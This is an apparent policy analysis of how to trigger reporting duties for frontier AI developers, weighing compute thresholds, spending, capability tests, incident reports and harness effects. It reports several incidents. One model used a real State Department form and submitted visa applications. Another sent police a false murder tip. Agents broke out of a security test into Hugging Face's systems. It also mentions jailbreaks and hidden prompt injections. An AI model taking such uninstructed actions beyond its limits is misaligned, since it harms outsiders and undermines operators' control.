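Neither measure covers a developer that achieves a lot with little money. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. In that case, they would still want special rules for the largest developers, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

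A more ambitious version of the developer-based approach would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering one for AI that every frontier developer would have to follow, though someone would still have to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

### Reporting a test result

A rule based on tested capability has to specify the test, who runs it and when, and what score triggers a report. An authority could, for example, keep a private set of 100 hacking tasks and require a report within a week of any model completing 50 of them. This requirement would apply regardless of compute, parameter count or the developer's revenue.

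Developers already set their own thresholds, but as written descriptions rather than scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has "High" and "Critical" levels for cyberattacks. In the 2025 version, a model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at that level. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later.

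Those dates show how much the wording of a trigger matters. If a law had required a report once OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, officials would have had two days' notice of the release. If it had required one as soon as OpenAI couldn't rule this out, they would have had 27 days. The earlier trigger would produce some false alarms, but officials would lose little more than the time it takes to read each report.

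Anthropic has one level for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models and their test results, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A report that gave only the CB-2 verdict would have left out the most worrying part of the finding. An authority should therefore ask for the results and the reasoning, including when the developer decides that a model has not crossed a level.

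Writing a company's own thresholds into law would also be unwise, because the company could change them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. If the law referred to OpenAI's Critical level, OpenAI could postpone its next report by redefining Critical. The authority would have to adopt its own definition or use the company's definition as it stood on a specified date.

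Within a year or two, every serious model may pass a fixed test. The EU avoids this problem by defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, points out. The European Commission can also amend the EU's compute threshold, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of the state's threshold. The think tank wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes over time, based on the capabilities relevant to each risk.

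A relative definition keeps the number of reports manageable, but it can exclude models that are still dangerous. China's top-10 test and the EU's definition both have this weakness. If a model can help someone make a weapon this year, it can still do so next year, even if ten better models have come out by then. A fixed test is better for that kind of risk, however many models pass it.

### Who would want to find out?

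If finding a dangerous capability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive perverse, and especially damaging because the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about frontier models. They also point out that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to determine.

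Developers can also understate a model's ability unintentionally. A tester may give up too early or write poor instructions, and a model may refuse tasks it could do. The score also varies with the harness, the software around the model. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, since a model rarely completes 50 difficult hacking tasks by accident.

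The best answer to both problems is to use spending or compute to decide which companies must test their models, and to use the test results to decide how much those companies must report. A covered developer couldn't then avoid reporting by not testing. The authority could require tests on partly trained checkpoints as well as the finished model, which would partly answer the complaint that test results come too late.

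This doesn't help with developers that no other trigger identifies, because the authority can't order a company it doesn't know about to run a test.

### Showing models to Washington before release

The Commerce Department's mandatory survey of January 2024 required some developers to submit safety test results before releasing their models. The department wouldn't say which developers, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024).

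The Trump administration returned to the idea in May 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) connects the change to Anthropic's Mythos and other models that could find security flaws very quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

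In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework was nearly final but that big questions remained, including what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was truly voluntary. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave developers reason to doubt that it was voluntary. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who blamed those controls on how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns. A developer that read this would probably hesitate to decline an invitation to share its next model.

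ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* goes further, claiming that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a federal law and has an interest in making the present arrangement look arbitrary, so this claim needs better evidence. But the complaint about criteria is fair, because without a published definition, developers can't tell whether the government expects to see their models, and outsiders don't know which models it has seen.

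Government testers who have the model itself could learn far more than they would from a form, but only about companies that cooperate and only shortly before release. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September has a similar limit. The signatories promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, which should produce useful test results, but the accord is voluntary and covers only those six companies.

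### The order of 9 October 2026

Incident reporting became a federal demand within a few days. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during testing. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form couldn't load it, found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

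The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up five days earlier, responded the same day. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes the version of the task force's statement posted by the Federal Trade Commission's public affairs director, which says companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and act quickly to remedy any harm. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the task force's leaders told Axios this was "not optional".

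Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, describes the demand as mandatory for all AI companies, with no exemption for small ones. But the statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties, and press reports of it don't mention a statute or a definition of "incident".

Events over the next week make it look more like a warning than a rule. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safeguards). On 17 October its chairman, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's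 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around 12 February 2027.

A company would still be foolish to ignore the demand. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could use export law against a single developer at a few hours' notice. That gives a large American company a strong reason to report, but a small foreign one almost none.

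### What counts as an incident

On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies offered a definition of a "control incident" in a list of voluntary practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that one occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI.

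The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding commands in a web page. The jailbreak that alarmed officials in Washington in June therefore probably wouldn't count as a control incident, even though Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks.

State law is much narrower. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the 20 visa applications would almost certainly not count. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

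### Late reports about the wrong model

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows how little an incident may reveal about capability. On 18 July a model practising tasks on randomly chosen websites sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* identifies it as Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. An official who judged Anthropic's abilities by this incident would badly underestimate them, and a stronger model that never misbehaved would not be reported.

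Other incidents reveal a great deal about a model's abilities. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they showed they could attack real targets, which no compute figure could have established. Incident reports are good evidence of what a model could do at the time, but they are a poor way to identify all the capable models.

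Incident reports also arrive late. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. A duty to report immediately could have shortened only the nine-day delay. To shorten the 72 days before discovery, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep logs, as the federal practices recommend.

Defenders of incident reporting can answer that much of its value comes from reports of near-misses, events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. Hoefer argues that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals a single failure. The federal practices include a channel for reporting near-misses. An authority that received such reports from training runs would sometimes learn of a dangerous ability before it harmed anyone outside the company.

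Companies may not volunteer such reports, because a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would help anyone suing them. American aviation has addressed a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Michael's system could copy this by sending near-misses to an agency that doesn't enforce anything. The task force takes the opposite approach by threatening not to tolerate late notification.

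Bommasani and colleagues add that incident reports are worth collecting even if they reveal little about capability, because they show officials whether existing law can deal with the harms that occur. That goal differs from tracking capability and justifies a different threshold, so the authority should want incident reports about Haiku 4.5 as well as Mythos 5.

### Joining triggers with "or"

Spending, tests and incidents miss different things, so a drafter could require a report from any developer that meets at least one of several conditions. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both "or" and "and" as possibilities for joining the conditions. If a rule uses "and", as SB 53 does for its full duties, each added condition gives developers another way to avoid the rule. Deliberate avoidance is much harder with "or", because a developer has to stay below every threshold.

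The drawback is that more companies come under the rule, including some with nothing significant to report. A short first notice, as in the American proposal of 2024, would limit the burden. A company that qualified only through its spending might file one page a year.

A combined rule could, for instance, require reports from any developer that passes a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, spends at least $1 billion a year on AI, reaches a fixed score on a government test, or has a serious control incident. A well-funded start-up with no revenue would qualify through its spending. A developer with an unusually efficient training method might qualify through its test score, if it took the test.

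### D and E under these triggers

D would come under a spending rule if it planned to spend $1 billion in the year, and its regular reports would then cover the training run, the five months of internal use and the copy of the weights abroad. This is the first trigger considered that would keep D reporting through the whole period. Under SB 53, D would become a frontier developer on the day it started training, but wouldn't have to tell the state. If D had earned less than $500 million the year before, officials might hear nothing until it released the model or had a critical safety incident.

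A capability trigger could produce a report about D's unfiltered model up to five months before the first sale, if D tested it promptly. An incident rule might produce no report, or a report about one of D's older, weaker models.

E spent about $7 million on 3.5 million chip-hours, less than 1% of the spending threshold. The June 2025 text of New York's act came closest to covering its model, because it counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. E's model might have qualified, but E would have been exempt because it hadn't spent $100 million.

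A test could show that E's model is nearly as good as D's, whatever it cost. But nobody would have ordered E to test the model, and E had no reason to volunteer. Once the weights are public, other people run the model on their own machines, where E can't see what it does. If it then causes an incident, the victim will have to report it.

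## How well training compute predicts capability

Compute thresholds in laws and draft laws are based on the assumption that a model trained with more compute can usually do more. This assumption works well for models that differ a thousandfold in compute, but it is much less reliable when they differ tenfold, as the European and American thresholds do. Better training methods can probably make up a tenfold difference in about two years.

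### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers have found that loss falls very regularly as compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the basic relationship as

$$\log e = a + b\log c$$

where *e* is the model's error, *c* is its training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from data. Because *b* is negative, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. If *b* were −0.05, for instance, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%.

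Officials want to know what a model can do, and loss measures that only indirectly. As compute grows, test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, starting near chance, then rising quickly and finally levelling off near full marks. A steady fall in loss can therefore appear as a sudden jump in scores on a particular test.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. A rule that only tries to track capability doesn't depend on the last correlation, so compute should work somewhat better for it than for a rule about risk.

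### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler nevertheless argued that compute was the best measure available for an initial filter. The filter would pick out models for a closer look, and officials would then use test results to decide what the developers had to do. Cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, so crossing a compute threshold might require a notification but not an expensive safeguard. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they start a full risk assessment.

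Heim and Koessler argue that one of the main advantages of training compute as a measure is that developers can't easily game it. A developer could change a model's score on one benchmark without changing much else, but training the same design with less compute makes the whole model worse. Better training methods do reduce the compute needed, which Heim and Koessler call "natural progress rather than active circumvention". That distinction matters less to an authority that only wants to know the model exists than it would to a prosecutor, because an efficient model stays below the threshold whatever its developer intended.

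### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence came from small models that beat large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 22 times as many parameters.

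The Falcon example exaggerates the difference in compute, though. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, that is 7.2×10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8×10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which is still a serious problem for any threshold between those two figures.

Hooker also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. The separate American threshold for biology models, 10²³, seemed too low to her because one model had exceeded it sixfold without appearing clearly riskier than earlier ones. She recommended a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's new models, and an index that combines several measures of performance.

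Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both consider compute a crude measure and want regulators to use other measures too. They differ mainly on how fast the link between compute and risk is changing. Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, if at all, while Hooker thought it was already changing too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

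### GPT-5 and the growth of post-training

Hooker's view soon looked stronger. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training (the main run over a huge body of text) as for post-training (which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason). Around September 2024, new methods made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, but warns that the figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

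OpenAI used these methods for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. It also quotes the Epoch analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

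Epoch estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. If that is right, a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed OpenAI's best model. California's law would still have covered OpenAI as a developer if GPT-4.5 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which seems likely.

The growth of post-training also undermines Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute. They made it partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute and rarely more than 14%. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1%, post-training compute would equal pre-training compute after eight months, so the pace couldn't last long, but the amount would no longer be negligible. The European Commission's decision to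 count post-training therefore looks better justified now than it did in 2024.

GPT-5 is consistent with compute still mattering, because Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch bases this on projections that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final training run takes only a small part of such a budget, and the Commission's guidelines exclude failed experiments from the compute count. A developer's total research computing may therefore predict the quality of its best model better than the compute of any single run.

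### Strong models far below the threshold

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one score. The table shows the ECI score and training compute of models for which Epoch AI gives both.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 | Likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 142 | Likely |
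| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 142 | Confident |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 147 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 | Speculative |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146 | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148 | Likely |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, when a capability filter should do the reverse. Kimi K2.5 also roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. The uncertainty ranges for their scores overlap almost completely, so neither is clearly better. Even if Epoch has overestimated Grok 4's compute fivefold, Kimi K2.5 would still have used only about one-seventeenth as much.

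Using Epoch's data, ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs were near 2×10²⁵ FLOP as of 20 October 2026. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is 25 times as high. The compute used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of four or five each year, so if capability depended on compute alone, Chinese developers should be at least two years behind.

On 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had previously estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

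The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated networks, including a company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

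DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested, did worse on the company network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. AISI warns that its results don't extend to other capabilities and don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

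Public benchmarks may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, whose authors run the WeirdML benchmark, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate it if the companies hosting open models for the testers run them badly. Doubling Epoch's figure would give eight months, still far less than two years. Better methods explain part of the difference, and some developers may also have trained on the answers of stronger models.

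A government with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would learn about the first model to reach a new level of capability if the developer used enough compute to cross the threshold. It might receive no report when an open-weight model, which anyone could download, reached the same level less than a year later.

### Parameters and compute in mixture-of-experts models

Some of the strongest open models have very large weights files but modest compute totals. Consider a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and assume that its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. The training compute is

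$$6 \times 49\times10^{9} \times 20\times10^{12} \approx 5.9\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is below the EU's threshold and about one seventeenth of 10²⁶. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP with the same total size and data, which exceeds both thresholds. The mixture-of-experts model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 34 trillion training tokens and 10²⁶ at 340 trillion.

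The experts are sections of the model, and a small component sends each token to only a few of them. Hooker asked whether regulators should count the compute of every expert or only the active ones, and recommended counting every expert. When a developer trains the experts together, both methods give the same total, because each expert processes only its share of the tokens. Adding up those shares gives 5.9×10²⁴ operations. Multiplying the tokens by all 1 trillion parameters would count operations that no chip carried out. Hooker's question matters when a developer trains experts separately and joins them later. The developer should then add up the compute of the separate runs.

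The parameters that a mixture-of-experts model leaves inactive for a given token still help, because they let it store more knowledge without more computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters will usually outperform a dense model of 49 billion parameters trained on the same data, even though both take the same compute to train.

Counting total parameters instead would also miss some models. China's proposed threshold of two trillion would exclude the model in this example. It would also exclude GLM-5.2, the best open model in AISI's hacking tests, because its developer, Z.ai, has no model that large, according to ChinaTalk. Only the draft's top-10 test could cover GLM-5.2.

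### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens and colleagues offer the best evidence that compute predicts capability. They estimated the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects. They then separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date, developer, and anything else specific to the model.

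Ten times the training compute raised a typical score from 50% to about 69%. Among the larger half of the models from major developers, which are the models that thresholds are meant to cover, the same increase raised it only to about 61%. Compute still had a clear effect on those models.

The paper's main finding is that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. This comes from splitting the best model's score in each period into parts, with compute accounting for 77% of the score in the first period and 88% in the last. It does not measure how well compute ranks the leading models against one another. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. The frontier figure is so much higher because the compute used to train the best models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any gain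 in efficiency.

Efficiency varied widely even within the same company. After adjusting for release dates, the authors found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th to reach the same capability (for example, 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.4×10²⁴). On a test of difficult mathematics, the difference was 186-fold. Compute probably predicts specialised skills, including dangerous ones, less well than it predicts general ability.

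The data end in March 2025, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues couldn't count the compute those models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it remained the most important factor. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that compute used while answering could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it.

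### How fast a threshold erodes

Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years, a developer can match a model that originally took *C*₀ with only

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

The table applies this to a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years later | Compute needed if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Compute needed if it improves 6 times a year |
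|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.7×10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²³ |

At the chip price and utilisation assumed for developer D, the first model would cost about $139 million to train. Three years later, a developer could match it for about $5.1 million at the slower rate, or $640,000 at the faster one.

Published estimates don't settle which rate is right. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the field improved efficiency by 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4 times a year. The standard error on their estimate of progress suggests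 a range of roughly 2 to 5.5 times a year. For the major developers alone, their results imply an improvement of only about 2.2 times over the whole period and are statistically consistent with no improvement.

Shared methods account for only part of the gain, because developers also have techniques of their own. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a modest MMLU-Pro score, and found that the compute required fell 50-fold in about two years, which would be at least sixfold a year. However, the later model in this comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on about 94 billion tokens. The paper's compute figure matches the retraining alone. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, and including that compute would eliminate the reduction.

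A threefold improvement each year is therefore a reasonable central guess, and sixfold is near the top of the range. Neither figure includes the full effect of the reasoning methods that spread after September 2024.

Developer E finishes its model fourteen months after D starts training, with one fortieth of D's compute. At the rates above, better methods could make up for a factor of 3.6 to 8 of that shortfall in that time. If E's model turns out nearly as good as D's, the answers E collected through D's API probably make up for most of the rest.

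A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because chips get cheaper and developers use more of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. An authority could receive more and more reports on models that have become ordinary, while more capable ones stay below the threshold.

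Lawmakers should lower the threshold over time if they want to keep covering the same capabilities, or raise it if they want to limit the number of reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, and that the AI Act has no automatic formula for updating it. According to Epoch's figures, that increase would remove the presumption of systemic risk from GPT-5 and every Chinese model released by October 2026.

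A rule with two thresholds would handle this better. For example, developers could file a one-page notice for any model above 10²⁴ FLOP and answer detailed questions only above a higher threshold, which would rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. Officials would then at least have the names of efficient models and could test the most promising ones.

### The missing figures for 2026

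The highest scores still come from developers with enormous computing resources. In Epoch's spring 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The best Chinese model listed, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. This is only weak evidence that compute matters, because the American companies also have more money and can hire more researchers. Epoch estimates that xAI used more compute for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

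Properly checking how well training compute predicts capability would require compute figures for the latest closed models, and no public estimates appear to exist. Epoch gives none for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. In 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders still can't tell whether the prediction was right.

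Even the estimates for older closed models conflict. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, using an estimate from a website that tracks models. Epoch expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which suggests at most about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or one eighth as much. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's estimates and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier, but that version leaves out large closed models, including GPT-4.5.

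If the European Commission each year compared the compute figures in developers' mandatory reports with its own test results, it could measure how quickly the compute threshold was becoming a worse guide to capability, instead of relying on outside guesses. Developers would want the Commission to keep the comparison confidential, because a model's compute and test results together reveal how efficient its developer's methods are.

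## What the weights alone do not show

The same weights can score very differently on tests depending on the software around them, the money spent on running them and the requests that the provider blocks, so a model has no single set of results to compare with its compute. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without holding its weights, by training on its answers. A rule that treats the weights file as the unit of capability accounts poorly for both.

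### One model, two harnesses

A model's weights don't change while it works, so at each step its only information about earlier steps is what its harness, the software around it, feeds back to it.

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tried them on about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions they needed to finish each level as a human baseline. The test measures both whether a model finishes and how few actions it needs.

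In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. With that harness, the model keeps only its own written notes between moves. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

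The two scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model works through a problem before acting. The table gives all the results, with each run's total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
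| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 points higher in OpenAI's harness than in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness still beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. The better runs were also cheaper, so an authority can't assume that whoever pays most to run a model gets the best results from it.

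TNW also admits that its launch coverage mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, but the mixed comparison made its score look nearly thirteen times as high. An official comparing filings from several developers could easily make the same mistake if developers didn't have to report the harness on the form.

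Sol's own score had already been in dispute. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claimed that Sol scored three times as high when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the claim more believable. If it is right, a filing based on the standard score would have reported only a third of what Sol could score with the same weights.

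A harness probably matters less on most tasks than on ARC-AGI-3, where games take many moves and a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work it out again. The effect was much smaller on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model passed an average of 11.80 out of 16 stages in a single attempt. When the harness prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61.

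Tools, like memory, can affect a model's performance. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. They would be hard to predict from the weights.

### What a larger running budget buys

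Mathematics has a cleaner example of how to report a budget. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned 68 of them into a test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked problems he considered difficult and important, and nobody had solved any of them as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

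Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that keeps almost everything the same except the model. The model has no internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, algebra software, a memory and the ability to delegate work to subagents. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems under these rules, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models solved none. Epoch then ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

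Epoch changed the budget, the setup and the number of attempts together, so the three extra solutions don't measure the effect of money alone. Still, every successful attempt at those three problems cost more than $300 (from $363 to $1,384) and would have run out of money under the test's rules.

Based on the costs that Epoch lists, all the successful attempts together cost at most $5,400, or less than 3% of the spending, and the rest went to failed attempts. A developer that reported only its successes could make a solution appear to cost a few hundred dollars. Dividing the total spending by five gives $44,000, which is closer to what someone would have to spend without knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve.

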